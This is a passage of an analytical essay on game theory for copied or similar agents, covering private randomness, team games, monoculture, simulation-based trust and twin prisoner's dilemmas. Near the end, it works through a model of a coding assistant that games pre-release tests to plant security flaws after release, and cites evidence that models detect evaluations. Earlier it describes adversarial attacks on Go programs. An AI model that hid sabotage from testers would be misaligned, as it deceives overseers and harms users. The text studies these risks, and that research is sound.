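The first term covers meetings at the first shop, and the second covers meetings at the other. The expression is a U-shaped function of p, so its highest point is always at one end. Against Bob, Alice therefore does best by always sending both copies to the same shop, and Bob does best by going there too. Alice would then do better at the other shop, where her copies would score 5 instead of 4, and Bob would follow them again.

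By Nash's theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may mix, but the theorem relies on a mixture of two best replies also being a best reply. That condition fails here because the copies mix separately. When b is 1/2, sending both copies to the first shop or both to the second scores 4.5, but setting p to 1/2 scores only 2.25.

Wichardt's result is about games with imperfect recall, in which a player can forget what it knew or did earlier. A person who chooses a shop twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second, has the same problem as two copies who can't see each other's choices.

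The lack of an equilibrium also depends on assuming that if one of Alice's copies changes its policy, so does the other. If each copy instead treats the other's choice as fixed, both can settle on a shop even when Bob is sure to be there, since a copy that switched alone would score 0 instead of 4. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) takes an approach of this kind, treating a forgetful player as several selves, and proves that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in this sense. In the coffee-shop game, this equilibrium is stable only because each copy ignores that its twin, reasoning the same way, would switch too.

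### Storing random numbers in advance

The post's solution is for Alice to generate and memorize a long list of random numbers beforehand if she expects to play games like this. Her future copies will each have the list, so they can read the same entry and go to the same shop. They average 4.5, and Bob can do no better than guess.

The post presents this as a change to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance for all its copies. The post adds that the change may not matter much to the theory, which never specified very clearly how to act against other players. It matters more to anyone running copies of a program, because a copied seed gives the copies the correlation they need against Bob but is very bad for the mismatcher when two copies play matching pennies against each other.

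The copies have to keep the same place in the list. If one of them loses count, they meet only half the time and average 2.25, which is worse than always using the same shop. The list also has to stay secret. If Bob learns an entry with probability α, the copies average 4.5 − α/2. Even if he has the whole list, they score 4, as they would at a known meeting place. Every extra copy is another place from which the list could leak, and anyone who sees one copy walk into a shop knows where the other is going.

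One contributor to the discussion suggests generating pseudorandom digits mentally, starting from the date, instead of using a list. The contributor had practised this and thought such a method would be enough for this game. But Bob also knows the date, so the method would have to be secret.

### Teams that cannot share a secret

The general problem is that of a team whose members all want the same thing, facing one adversary. Von Stengel and Koller (1997) studied it in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. Each member may randomize, but only independently of the others. For two members with probabilities p and q, and an adversary who replies with b, the team chooses its probabilities to reach

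max over p and q of (min over b of u(p, q, b)),

where u is the team's average payoff. In words, the team picks the independent mixes that do best against the most damaging reply. Von Stengel and Koller showed that such a plan is always part of a Nash equilibrium in which each member counts as a separate player. In the coffee-shop game, the plan is to meet at a known shop for a score of 4, so a secret shared coin is worth an extra 0.5.

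The gain from a shared secret can be much larger. *Team-Maxmin Equilibrium* studies bounds on this gain, motivated by security problems in which one agency controls several units that can't communicate. Suppose a burglar hides in one of ten buildings, and two guards can make an arrest only if both enter the right building together. If the guards go to one particular building every time, the burglar avoids it. If each guard independently picks a building at random, they catch the burglar 1 percent of the time, and no other independent plan guarantees more. If they pick the building using a shared secret random number from 1 to 10, they succeed 10 percent of the time. With three guards, all needed for the arrest, the figures are 0.1 percent and 10 percent.

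A shared secret also makes planning simpler, because the team can then act as a single player in an ordinary two-player game. Without a shared secret, finding an equilibrium is difficult. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, note that finding an exact equilibrium is "CLS-complete", which places it among problems with no known fast general method.

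### Creating a secret during play

A team without a shared secret may be able to create one during play. If the members can see each other's moves and the adversary can't, one member's random move in this round can serve as a shared random number in the next. Gossner and Tomala (2007), in *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, worked out the most a team can guarantee in a class of such games. The team has to balance doing well now against producing signals it can use to correlate later.

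Suppose the burglar chooses a new building every night and never learns where the guards went. On the first night, each guard picks a building at random and sees which one the other picks, so they share two secret numbers. They use one to coordinate on each of the next two nights, then start again. Their chances of an arrest over the three nights are 1, 10 and 10 percent, an average of 7 percent, compared with 1 percent if they never coordinate.

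The same plan would be a mistake in the coffee-shop game. The copies would score 2.25 in the first round and 4.5 in each of the next two, for an average of 3.75, but they could score 4 every time by using a known shop. A secret bit adds only half a point to the round in which the copies use it, which is too little to make up for the points lost by creating it this way.

Simple machines can also be harder to predict together than alone. *The complexity of interacting automata* (Gossner, Hernández and Peretz, 2016) considers machines with m internal states. A machine's current state determines its action, and its next state depends on the current one and on what the other machine just did. Alone, such a machine must return to an earlier state within m steps and then repeat itself. Two machines responding to each other's actions can produce many different sequences that repeat only after a number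 of steps proportional to m log₂ m. For m = 1,000, m log₂ m is about 10,000.

The pair can do this because each machine has a rule for every possible action by its partner. A machine running alone leaves each state by only one route, so it uses only some of its rules, but with a partner it may leave the same state by different routes at different times. A partner that only repeats a fixed pattern, with a length proportional to log m, is enough to make the first machine's actions look random for a time proportional to m log m.

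An observer who knows only the machine's number of states still eventually learns to predict it. Each surprise rules out some of the possible machines, just as each wrong guess rules out some possible seeds. If the partner has two possible actions, Gossner and colleagues show that a machine with m states can produce at most about m log₂ m bits of surprise, however long play continues.

Exact copies gain nothing from pairing up in this way. If two identical machines start in the same state, each reads from the other the action it was about to take itself, so the pair repeats within m steps like a single machine. In the theorem, someone chooses the two machines together at random before play begins, so they usually differ but share a secret in their design.

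### What one copy gives away

An opponent can use similarity too. Suppose every copy of a program prefers the same face in matching pennies and shows it 60 percent of the time, using a separate private draw for each pick. A matcher doesn't know which face the copies prefer. It watches some picks and then always bets on the face it has seen more often, tossing a coin if there is a tie.

| Picks seen | Chance of identifying the preferred face | Share of later rounds the matcher wins |
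|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52.0% |
| 9 | 73% | 54.7% |
| 25 | 85% | 56.9% |
| 100 | 98% | 59.6% |

The matcher learns as much from seeing 100 copies once each as from seeing one copy 100 times, because every pick comes from the same probabilities. A copy can therefore be predictable in its first round, before it has any record of its own. People with different habits, like those in Osborne's crowd, don't have this problem, because the matcher can't learn one person's habits by watching 100 others.

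An opponent can also detect a small bias by observing many copies. If the copies show their preferred face with probability 1/2 + δ, the opponent needs to see roughly 1/δ² picks to be 98 percent sure which face it is. For a 51/49 bias, that is about 10,000 picks. Few agents play the same opponent that often, but the copies of a popular model could easily do so between them. The opponent then gains only 0.01 per round, but it does so against every copy.

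Copies that each choose evenly among their options, using independent randomness, have no shared pattern for an opponent to exploit. Sharing a random seed makes them more vulnerable, because an opponent who sees one copy move can know exactly what the others will do.

Foster warns that an opponent could use one agent's habits against others running the same model. This warning also applies to people who let a model decide for them. The more of them choose the same model, the more an opponent can gain from studying it, as long as their agents have similar prompts and settings.

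That condition matters. When Gemma answered immediately as mismatcher in the game with the largest prize, it picked heads 21, 40 and 25 percent of the time at three levels of stakes. Heads is the matcher's best reply to all of these rates, so an opponent who learned to play heads at one level would have been right to play it at the others. But at the middle level, the rate ranged from 2.5 to 97.5 percent depending on which letters stood for the options and which option came first. An opponent who had studied copies given one layout could lose by playing the same way against copies given another. Foster didn't test opponents who learn as they play.

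### Similarity without an exploiter

Foster sees this pooled learning about a popular model as a strategic counterpart to algorithmic monoculture, an idea from a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) explains that everyone can end up worse off when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each of them has. This happens because they all make the same mistakes. It can happen without an opponent, so evidence that agents behave alike, or even that this harms them, doesn't show that anyone is exploiting them.

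In Ezaki and colleagues' simulation, 50 language-model agents chose among 20 freight carriers every day for 30 days. With one set of carriers, GPT agents sent 34 to 38 of their 50 first-day requests to the same carrier, and agents running Claude or Gemini also chose it most often. No carrier could serve that many customers, so many requests went elsewhere, and the popular carrier's price rose. But the price followed a fixed rule based on demand, and no carrier had studied the agents or tried to profit from their shared preference.

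Mixing models had no clear effect on market concentration. Showing the agents each carrier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains. With better information about where the crowding was, the agents could crowd less without becoming less alike.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that monoculture is not inevitably disastrous. If every drug company used the same algorithm to rank promising compounds, they would still have a reason to pursue different ones, because only one company can patent each compound. Companies with different laboratories and budgets may well manage to choose differently. Copies of a language model might find this harder, because when they avoid the obvious answer, they often choose the same less obvious one.

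In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), Xiaoxue He compared 21 ChatGPT outages during US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. During the outages, small investors traded about 6 percent less, market-wide volatility was lower, and stocks moved together less. The strongest common movement explained 11.4 percent of the variation in short-term returns across the market during outages, compared with 17.0 percent at ordinary times.

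He attributes this to ChatGPT making investors' beliefs more alike. Outside outages, heavy selling by small investors was followed by price movements that later reversed, which suggests they had overreacted together. Someone trading against them might have profited, but the study doesn't identify anyone who did. It has no data on individual accounts, and the differences in selling between outages and other times were only marginally significant.

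Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang, *When AI Fails*, as field evidence that access to generative AI produced a monoculture in cryptocurrency trading. This too is evidence of similarity, but not evidence that an opponent exploited it.

Another outage study suggests that such similarity could outlast access to the AI. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, tracked automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption to AI services, the number of traders releasing a new trading program fell by about a third, but programs already in use kept trading. If an AI had helped write many of those programs and made them trade in similar ways, they would have continued to do so through the outage. Comparing trading during and outside outages would then miss this part of the similarity.

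Wu's data also include traders who profit from knowing other people's moves. In a "sandwich attack", a program detects someone's pending order, buys just before it goes through and sells just after. Because the attacker reads each order directly, the attack doesn't depend on any similarity between victims.

### An attack that carried over in Go

The clearest evidence that an opponent can learn from one agent and beat others comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an attacking program against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones that looked safe but could be captured. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Playing online without a computer's help, the researcher used it to win more than 90 percent of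 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran.

Pooled learning is most efficient when an attacker can run the program privately. The attacker can then practise against it as often as necessary before the contest that matters, rather than waiting to meet its copies in real contests.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. The same researcher beat Leela Zero, a separate superhuman program, even when it searched far more deeply than a person could. Others have since beaten a variety of top Go programs with similar attacks. The researchers warn that someone could develop an attack on a program with public code and use it on one whose code is secret.

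A private coin would probably not have protected these programs, because they lost by misjudging a particular kind of position. Go players see every move, so the attacker did not need to guess a hidden choice, and varying the programs' moves would not have corrected the misjudgment. Later versions of KataGo have trained against the attack, but the weakness has been hard to remove. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including further training against the attack. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the original attack.

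## When being predictable pays

In a game of pure conflict, a player gains nothing by becoming easier to predict. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) proves this for the case where one player can pay a fee to learn exactly what the other will do. No equilibrium gives the predicted player more than the value of the game, whatever the fee.

A predictable agent can lose every round of matching pennies. A matcher that simulates its opponent for a fee c earns 1 − c, while one that doesn't simulate can earn only 1/2 against a mismatcher that plays heads and tails at random with equal probability. If c is below 0.5, the matcher therefore always simulates, and the mismatcher always loses. At a fee of 0.4, the matcher gains only 0.1 per round over the value of the game, while the mismatcher loses 0.5, with the other 0.4 going to the fee.

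But players often share some interests. A borrower who intends to repay wants the lender to know it, and an agent that nobody can predict may find no one willing to deal with it.

### The trust game

Kovařík and colleagues, in the paper that distinguished the two kinds of simulation, give an example in which Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. The robot can invest the money and split a $40,000 profit with her, or it can steal the loan. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

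| | Robot cooperates | Robot betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If there is any chance that Alice will trust the robot, Bob does better to send one that betrays her, because he gets 100 instead of 20. Alice can easily predict this, so she walks out and both get nothing. The problem is that Bob has no way to show her that he has chosen a robot that won't betray her.

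Suppose Alice can pay 2 to find out exactly what the robot will do. Bob could send a cooperative robot and Alice could check it, in which case Alice would make 18 and Bob 20. But this isn't stable, because if the robot always cooperated, Alice would save the fee and trust it without checking, and Bob would then be tempted to send a robot that steals.

There is an equilibrium in which both players mix. Suppose Alice trusts blindly with probability t and simulates otherwise, and the robot betrays with probability d. The fee is c.

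- Bob gets 20 from cooperating and 100t from betraying. These are equal when t = 1/5.
- Alice gets 20 − 120d from trusting blindly and 20 − 20d − c from simulating. These are equal when d = c/100.

| Fee | Alice simulates | Robot betrays | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 2% | 17.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 20 |
| 16 | 80% | 16% | 0.8 | 20 |

Above a fee of about 16.7, Alice would lose money on average, so she walks out. Below that, lowering the fee makes Bob more honest but doesn't make Alice simulate him more often, because his temptation to steal determines how often she has to check.

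The 2023 paper proves that if this kind of simulation is cheap enough, it creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in every "generalized trust game", apart from some with tied payoffs. A generalized trust game is one in which both players would gain if the simulated player could publicly commit to one action. The old equilibrium also remains, because if Alice expects Bob to send a thief, she has no reason to pay to confirm it.

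### How a private coin destroys trust

These results assume that Alice learns the robot's exact action. If the robot tosses a private coin after she examines it, she learns only the probability r that it will cooperate.

Bob can exploit this because Alice would still trust a robot that cooperates 99 percent of the time, so he has no reason to send one that always cooperates. If the robot cooperates with probability r, trusting it is worth 20r − 100(1 − r), or 120r − 100, to Alice. That value falls to zero at r = 100/120, or about 83.3 percent, so Bob sets the rate there. If Alice then trusted the robot, Bob would average 33.3.

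Alice would need a rate of at least 85 percent to earn back a fee of 2. But once she has paid, the fee is gone whether or not she trusts the robot, so she will accept any rate above 83.3 percent, and Bob knows this. She therefore can't recover the fee and has no reason to pay it. Without a check, Bob sends a thief, and Alice walks out.

A private coin protects a mismatcher from its copy, but it leaves Bob with 0 instead of 20. He would do better with a robot that visibly had no source of randomness. Alice could then work out the robot's exact action by analyzing it, and the earlier equilibrium would be available again.

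Alice might also do better if she could credibly commit to rejecting any robot that cooperates less than 95 percent of the time, because Bob would then have a reason to send a more cooperative one. She can't do this in the model, where she always makes her best reply to what she finds, and trusting a 90 percent robot is worth 8 to her.

### Partial trust

A more cautious option for Alice can rescue cooperation. In a second version of the game, she can secretly register the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. This halves the profit but greatly reduces what the robot can steal:

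| | Robot cooperates | Robot betrays | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 | 120r − 100 |
| **Alice trusts partly** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 | 35r − 25 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what each choice is worth to Alice if the robot cooperates with probability r. Full and partial trust are equally good for her at r = 75/85, or about 88.2 percent. If Bob lowers r any further, Alice switches to partial trust, and his average falls from 29.4 to less than 15. So he keeps r at 88.2 percent, where trusting the robot is worth 5.9 to Alice, which gives her something to pay the fee from.

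In equilibrium with a fee of 2, Bob sends the 88.2 percent robot 92 percent of the time and a thief the rest. Alice simulates about 31 percent of the time, then gives full trust or walks out depending on what she finds. Otherwise she gives partial trust without simulating. She averages 3.4 and Bob 17.2. Both do worse than with pure-strategy simulation, and the arrangement now breaks down at a fee of about 4.8.

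Kovařík and colleagues extend the result to games with many levels of trust. For the result to hold, some cautious option must offer a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does. In this example, partial trust offers a gain of 10 for a risk of 25, while full trust offers a gain of 20 for a risk of 100. Lending half the money, with payoffs to Alice of 10 and −50, wouldn't help, because she could get the same average by tossing a coin between full trust and walking out. The simulated player must also gain enough from full trust to want to keep it.

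The robot must not be able to see how far Alice trusts it. If it could, Bob would program it to cooperate 83.3 percent of the time under full trust and always steal under partial trust. Partial trust would then be worthless to Alice, and she would be no better off than before. The paper proves more generally that if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, mixed-strategy simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both. The simulated player can respond harshly to every move except the one it wants the simulator to make, and give her no more for that move than she could have secured anyway.

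### Other effects on the players

Mixed-strategy simulation also helps in some games that combine trust with coordination. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer different projects but must choose the same one before the question of trust arises, and both would rather stay out than risk a failure. For some payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which Bob's robot mostly goes along with Alice's favourite project but occasionally tries for his, which gives Alice a reason to check.

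Nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium to a game that is better for both players, for either one, or for their total payoff. The problem is NP-hard, so such a method would also solve a huge range of other problems that have no known fast solution. Exact prediction is easier to analyse. If simulation uses few resources and the payoffs contain no coincidental ties, a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

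Being predictable can even help an agent at the expense of whoever predicts it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* gives this example, in which Alice chooses the row:

| | Bob picks left | Bob picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice picks up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice picks down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob always does better by playing left, so Alice plays down and gets 2 while Bob gets 1. If Alice can simulate Bob for free, there is a second equilibrium in which Bob can commit to playing right because Alice will see his choice. She then plays up and gets 1 while Bob gets 2.

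Exact prediction can also hurt both sides. Suppose Alice and Bob could each make 100 from a joint business, after which Bob would protect his share with a random four-letter password. Alice won't try to guess one password out of 456,976 when a wrong guess means prison. But if she could simulate Bob exactly, she would learn the password and take his money, so he would refuse to go into business with her. With mixed-strategy simulation, she would learn only that Bob picks his password at random. Kovařík and colleagues used this difference to construct games in which both players are better off when one can learn the other's probabilities, but not its exact actions.

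### Simulations within simulations

In the trust game, only Alice can simulate. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers two agents that together watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. Its main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0.

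One simulation isn't enough for cooperation. If the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, the agents that do watch one know they are real. Their actions can no longer influence their partner, so they defect.

The researchers therefore imagine a device that simulates the whole situation, including itself. Before each new simulation, the device has a small chance of not running it, which keeps the nesting from going on forever. Every agent sees the results of all simulations nested inside its own situation, but can't tell whether anyone is watching from outside.

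Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection, and let p be the probability that the device runs each further simulation. An agent about to act is real with probability 1 − p. If it is real, defecting gets it 5. If it is simulated, the agents watching will see the defection and defect too, and the real agents will end up with 1 each. The agents care only about real payoffs, so defecting is worth

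5(1 − p) + p,

compared with 3 for cooperating. Cooperation is at least as good if p is 1/2 or more. With a 1 percent chance of refusal, defecting is worth only 1.04.

A player in a repeated game with probability p of another round would make the same calculation. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two situations are equivalent for any game and any strategies. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. Agents don't need to accept evidential decision theory to cooperate here, because a simulated agent's actions affect what the real agents see.

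The results aren't always fair. In a repeated game with p close enough to 1, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. For example, one agent could demand the right to defect against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations they have seen is divisible by ten, and punish any refusal. The researchers expect people to use such a device only if everyone involved would gain, since each would have to hand the decision to an agent that the device can simulate.

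In matching pennies, the device changes nothing, because no outcome is better for both players. A private coin still works because each simulation makes a fresh toss.

A fixed limit on the number of simulations undermines cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the device never runs more than three, agents that have seen three know they are real and defect. Agents that have seen two then know that any agents watching them will defect anyway, so they defect too. The same reasoning leads agents that have seen one or none to defect.

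Private randomness can help agents cooperate if each simulates the other separately. If two programs each run the other and copy its choice, they never finish. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed adding a small probability that the program cooperates immediately without simulating anyone. Sooner or later one of the nested programs does so, and each program above it copies that choice. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run their opponents in this way, as an alternative to earlier constructions that they call "very brittle". One of those earlier programs cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so changing a single character would end the cooperation.

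### Choosing how predictable to make an agent

An agent's owner can often influence what it costs to predict the agent. In a contest like matching pennies, the owner should keep the design secret and give the agent a private coin. In the trust game, Bob should publish the design or help to pay for the analysis. He averages 20 if the fee is at most 16.7 and nothing if it is higher, so he gains nothing by reducing it below 16.7. He probably couldn't get it to zero anyway, because Alice would be tempted to check carelessly and keep some of the subsidy.

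Removing randomness may do more to make a program predictable than writing tidy code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered its accuracy only to 84 percent, but the models were significantly less accurate on programs that made random choices.

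Similarity between agents also lowers the fee. If Alice runs the same language model as Bob, she can test his agent's likely behaviour on her own copy, provided she knows its instructions. But her copy would show her only how often it cooperates, and when she knows only that, Bob is tempted to cut that rate to 83.3 percent. To win full trust, he might have to run the agent at a temperature of zero and let Alice verify this.

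An owner also has to decide what the agent should be predictable about. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player's strategy is a short document that everyone can read. One player can either split 60 units equally with the other or keep them all. A language model reads both documents and works out what that player would do. In Glass's tournament of nine strategies, the one that always shared came second to last and the one that always took everything came last, though both were perfectly predictable. The winner shared only with players that would share with it.

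In this game, an agent gains about as much from receiving one share as it loses by giving five. A cooperative agent therefore loses much more when others misread it as selfish than when it shares with the wrong player. The language models that judged the tournament mostly interpreted the documents the same way, except for a few strategies that depended on how a player treats third parties. The rankings also depend on which nine strategies took part.

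Even an owner who wants to be open has to convince others that the agent they examine is the one they will deal with. Bob could show Alice false code, or show her the real code and change it afterwards. The agent might also recognize that it is being examined and behave well only until the examination ends.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, work through an example in which a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 tasks if it passes them all. Suppose the assistant gains 1 from each security flaw it plants after release and nothing from honest work. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, it has to choose a single probability q of planting a flaw, and it maximizes

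(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000q.

The assistant's best q is 1/1,001. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws rather than 10,000. Testing therefore catches many bad agents and restrains the others. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls these effects screening and disciplining. If the assistant can recognize a test, it passes every time and then plants a flaw in every task.

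Current models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of both. Given one of each, the models would identify the test 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. The researchers asked the models directly, so the results measure whether models can detect a test, not how often they think about whether they are in one or act on it.

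An agent can evade testing even if it only occasionally sees something in real use that could never appear in a test. It can behave perfectly until it sees such a clue, so running more tests won't catch it. A company can make the tests more realistic, or restrict the agent in real use to the kinds of task the tests already cover. Restricting the agent makes it less useful, but is easier to do when the real tasks are simple.

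## Whether to try to influence a rival's decision

An agent that can't predict its rival might try to change what the rival does. It could make a public commitment or a threat, or play in a way that teaches the rival a habit. These methods all affect the rival causally. Some decision theorists think similar agents have another option. If two agents tend to choose alike, an agent that cooperates gets evidence that the other is cooperating too, even though its choice doesn't cause the other's.

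### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies that choose without communicating. The table lists the first twin's payoff first.

| | Second twin cooperates | Second twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First twin cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First twin defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each twin gets 1 for defecting, plus 2 if the other cooperates. Defecting therefore earns a twin 1 more whatever the other does, but each gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect.

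Let d be the probability that the other twin cooperates if this one does, minus the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. Cooperating gives up 1 but raises the expected payoff from the other twin's choice by 2d, so its conditional expected payoff is higher than defecting's when d is above 1/2. If the choices match at the same rate m whichever way a twin chooses, d equals 2m − 1, and cooperating does better on this measure only when m is above 0.75. At m = 0.8, the expected payoff is 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

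The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the other twin's cooperation is worth G instead of 2, d must be above 1/G. With G = 10, a match rate above 55 percent is enough.

### Whether the correlation should count

A causal reasoner ignores d. If it thinks its twin will cooperate with probability h, it expects 2h from cooperating and 2h + 1 from defecting, so it defects. A friend who had already seen the twin's answer and wanted you to score as many points as possible would hope you defect, whichever answer they had seen. It seems odd to cooperate when you know a better-informed friend would advise against it.

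Hofstadter argued in 1983 that superrational players should cooperate, because either all of them will cooperate or all of them will defect. He tested this with 20 friends, who each made a single choice that applied to their games with all 19 others. Six cooperated, expecting the others to reason the same way, but the other 14 defected. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator earned $15.

That expectation is much safer with exact copies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines two deterministic programs in identical rooms, each with a whiteboard. Both programs write the same thing, however far apart they are. Carlsmith thinks each program in some sense controls both boards, and that defecting against such a twin would be a mistake. A pair of dice in one room would break this link, but in the prisoner's dilemma the twins gain nothing by breaking it. If both chose by tossing fair coins,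 their average payoff would be 1.5 instead of the 2 they each get by cooperating.

Another approach is to ask which rule an agent would have chosen in advance. If a developer writes one program to run as both twins, that decision causes both choices, so even a developer who reasons causally would make the program cooperate. The program can then follow that rule without relying on its own choice as evidence of its twin's.

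The approach is less helpful when the rivals have different developers, because each developer would gain by making only its own program defect. A causal reasoner that commits to a rule today also considers only what the commitment will cause, such as how later copies behave, and still ignores any resemblance to rivals that already exist.

### Correlation that disappears on reflection

The evidential argument is weaker for copies of a language model, because the software draws each copy's tokens separately. Suppose the model cooperates with probability p. If it knows p exactly, its own choice gives it no evidence about its copy's choice, because the copy will cooperate with probability p whatever the model chooses. Then d is zero, and an evidential reasoner defects.

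The model's choice is evidence only to the extent that it is unsure of p. The forum post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* works out how much this matters. If the model's estimate of p has mean μ and variance v, then

d = v / (μ(1 − μ)).

| What the model believes about p | d | Evidential choice |
|---|---|---|
| Either 0 or 1, with equal probability | 1 | cooperate |
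| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | defect |
| Exactly 1/2 | 0 | defect |

A model could learn its own p by running itself many times and counting the results. It would then lose its evidential reason to cooperate, even though its copy would be just as similar to it as before.

Choosing a rule in advance avoids this problem. If both copies cooperate with probability p, each gets an average payoff of 1 + p, which is highest at p = 1 whether or not they know p.

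When agents are similar but not identical, reflection can also break the correlation between them. An agent may realize that its rival will probably cooperate and decide to exploit this. An exact copy in the same situation would have the same thought, but a merely similar rival might not.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

A person who doubts evidential decision theory might still have reason to follow it. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue for this in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, using a version of Newcomb's problem, which involves a predictor and has much the same structure as the twin prisoner's dilemma. Box A contains one dose of a life-saving cure. Box B contains ten doses if the predictor expected you to take only box B, and nothing if she expected you to take both. She is right 99 percent of the time.

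Taking both boxes saves one more life whatever box B contains, so one life is at stake on causal reasoning. On evidential reasoning, you expect to save 9.9 lives by taking only box B and 1.1 by taking both, a difference of 8.8.

Suppose you care about everyone equally, and many other people face the same problem and tend to choose as you do. Your choice is then also evidence about how many lives they will save. This raises the evidential stakes but not the causal stakes.

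If you are 99 percent confident in causal decision theory and 1 percent confident in evidential decision theory, and you weight the stakes by those confidences, evidential theory determines your choice once its stakes exceed 99 lives. Your own choice accounts for 8.8 lives. If your taking only box B makes each other person just 1 percentage point more likely to do the same, each person adds 0.088 lives, so about 1,025 people are enough to reach 99. The future could contain vastly more. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that altruists should usually do what evidential theory recommends, even if they think the theory is probably wrong.

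They discuss several objections, one of which is that you need a further theory to decide how to weigh the first two, and you could be uncertain about that theory too, and so on without end. They regard this as a major unsolved problem. Another objection is that some people might tend to choose the opposite of what you choose. They reply that you would need a special reason to think such people are the majority, and that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence.

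The evidential stakes can also fall, though MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare. In one of their examples, you have an evil twin who makes the same choice as you with half as much money, and spends it undoing your good work. This cuts the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800, while the causal stakes stay at $10,000.

A more general worry is that the argument hardly depends on how plausible evidential theory is. In a universe with infinitely many people like you, MacAskill and colleagues' version works for any confidence in the theory above zero. Many people distrust Pascal's wager for a similar reason. It is the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is so large.

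The wager doesn't work in matching pennies. An altruist doesn't care who wins, because the payoffs always add up to 1, and a selfish player doesn't care how similar players do elsewhere.

### Why a private coin blocks influence

In matching pennies, a selfish player also can't profit from treating its choice as evidence of its rival's. Any correlation between their picks harms one of the players, and that player can end it by tossing a private coin.

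Commitments and threats fail for the same reason, because a player who tosses such a coin still averages 1/2 whatever its rival announces.

### Agents that can see how similar they are

Agents will rarely know that they are exact copies, but they may have some information about how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this case using two owners who each submit a policy. Before acting, each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are.

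The owners don't need evidential decision theory to cooperate, because changing one policy causes a change in the number the other policy receives.

Their main example uses the payoffs above with G = 3. Each policy cooperates if the reported difference is at most a threshold its owner chooses. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both owners set the threshold at 1, both policies always cooperate.

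Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that its policy will sometimes defect. The gap is now 0.1, so this policy defects 20 percent of the time, and its owner gains 0.2. But the rival's policy also responds to the gap by defecting 10 percent of the time, and the first owner loses 0.3. The first owner loses more than it gains from the change, so full cooperation is an equilibrium.

With a suitable measure of difference, the owners can reach any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee for itself. In matching pennies, the only such outcome gives each player 1/2, but in the prisoner's dilemma some of these outcomes are very unequal. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff under extra conditions, including that copies look at least as similar to each other as any other pair does.

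Machine learning can find such equilibria, but only with help. The experiments in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* used a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating was a complicated task. Each player scored −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both defected. When two neural networks took turns learning to respond to each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection.

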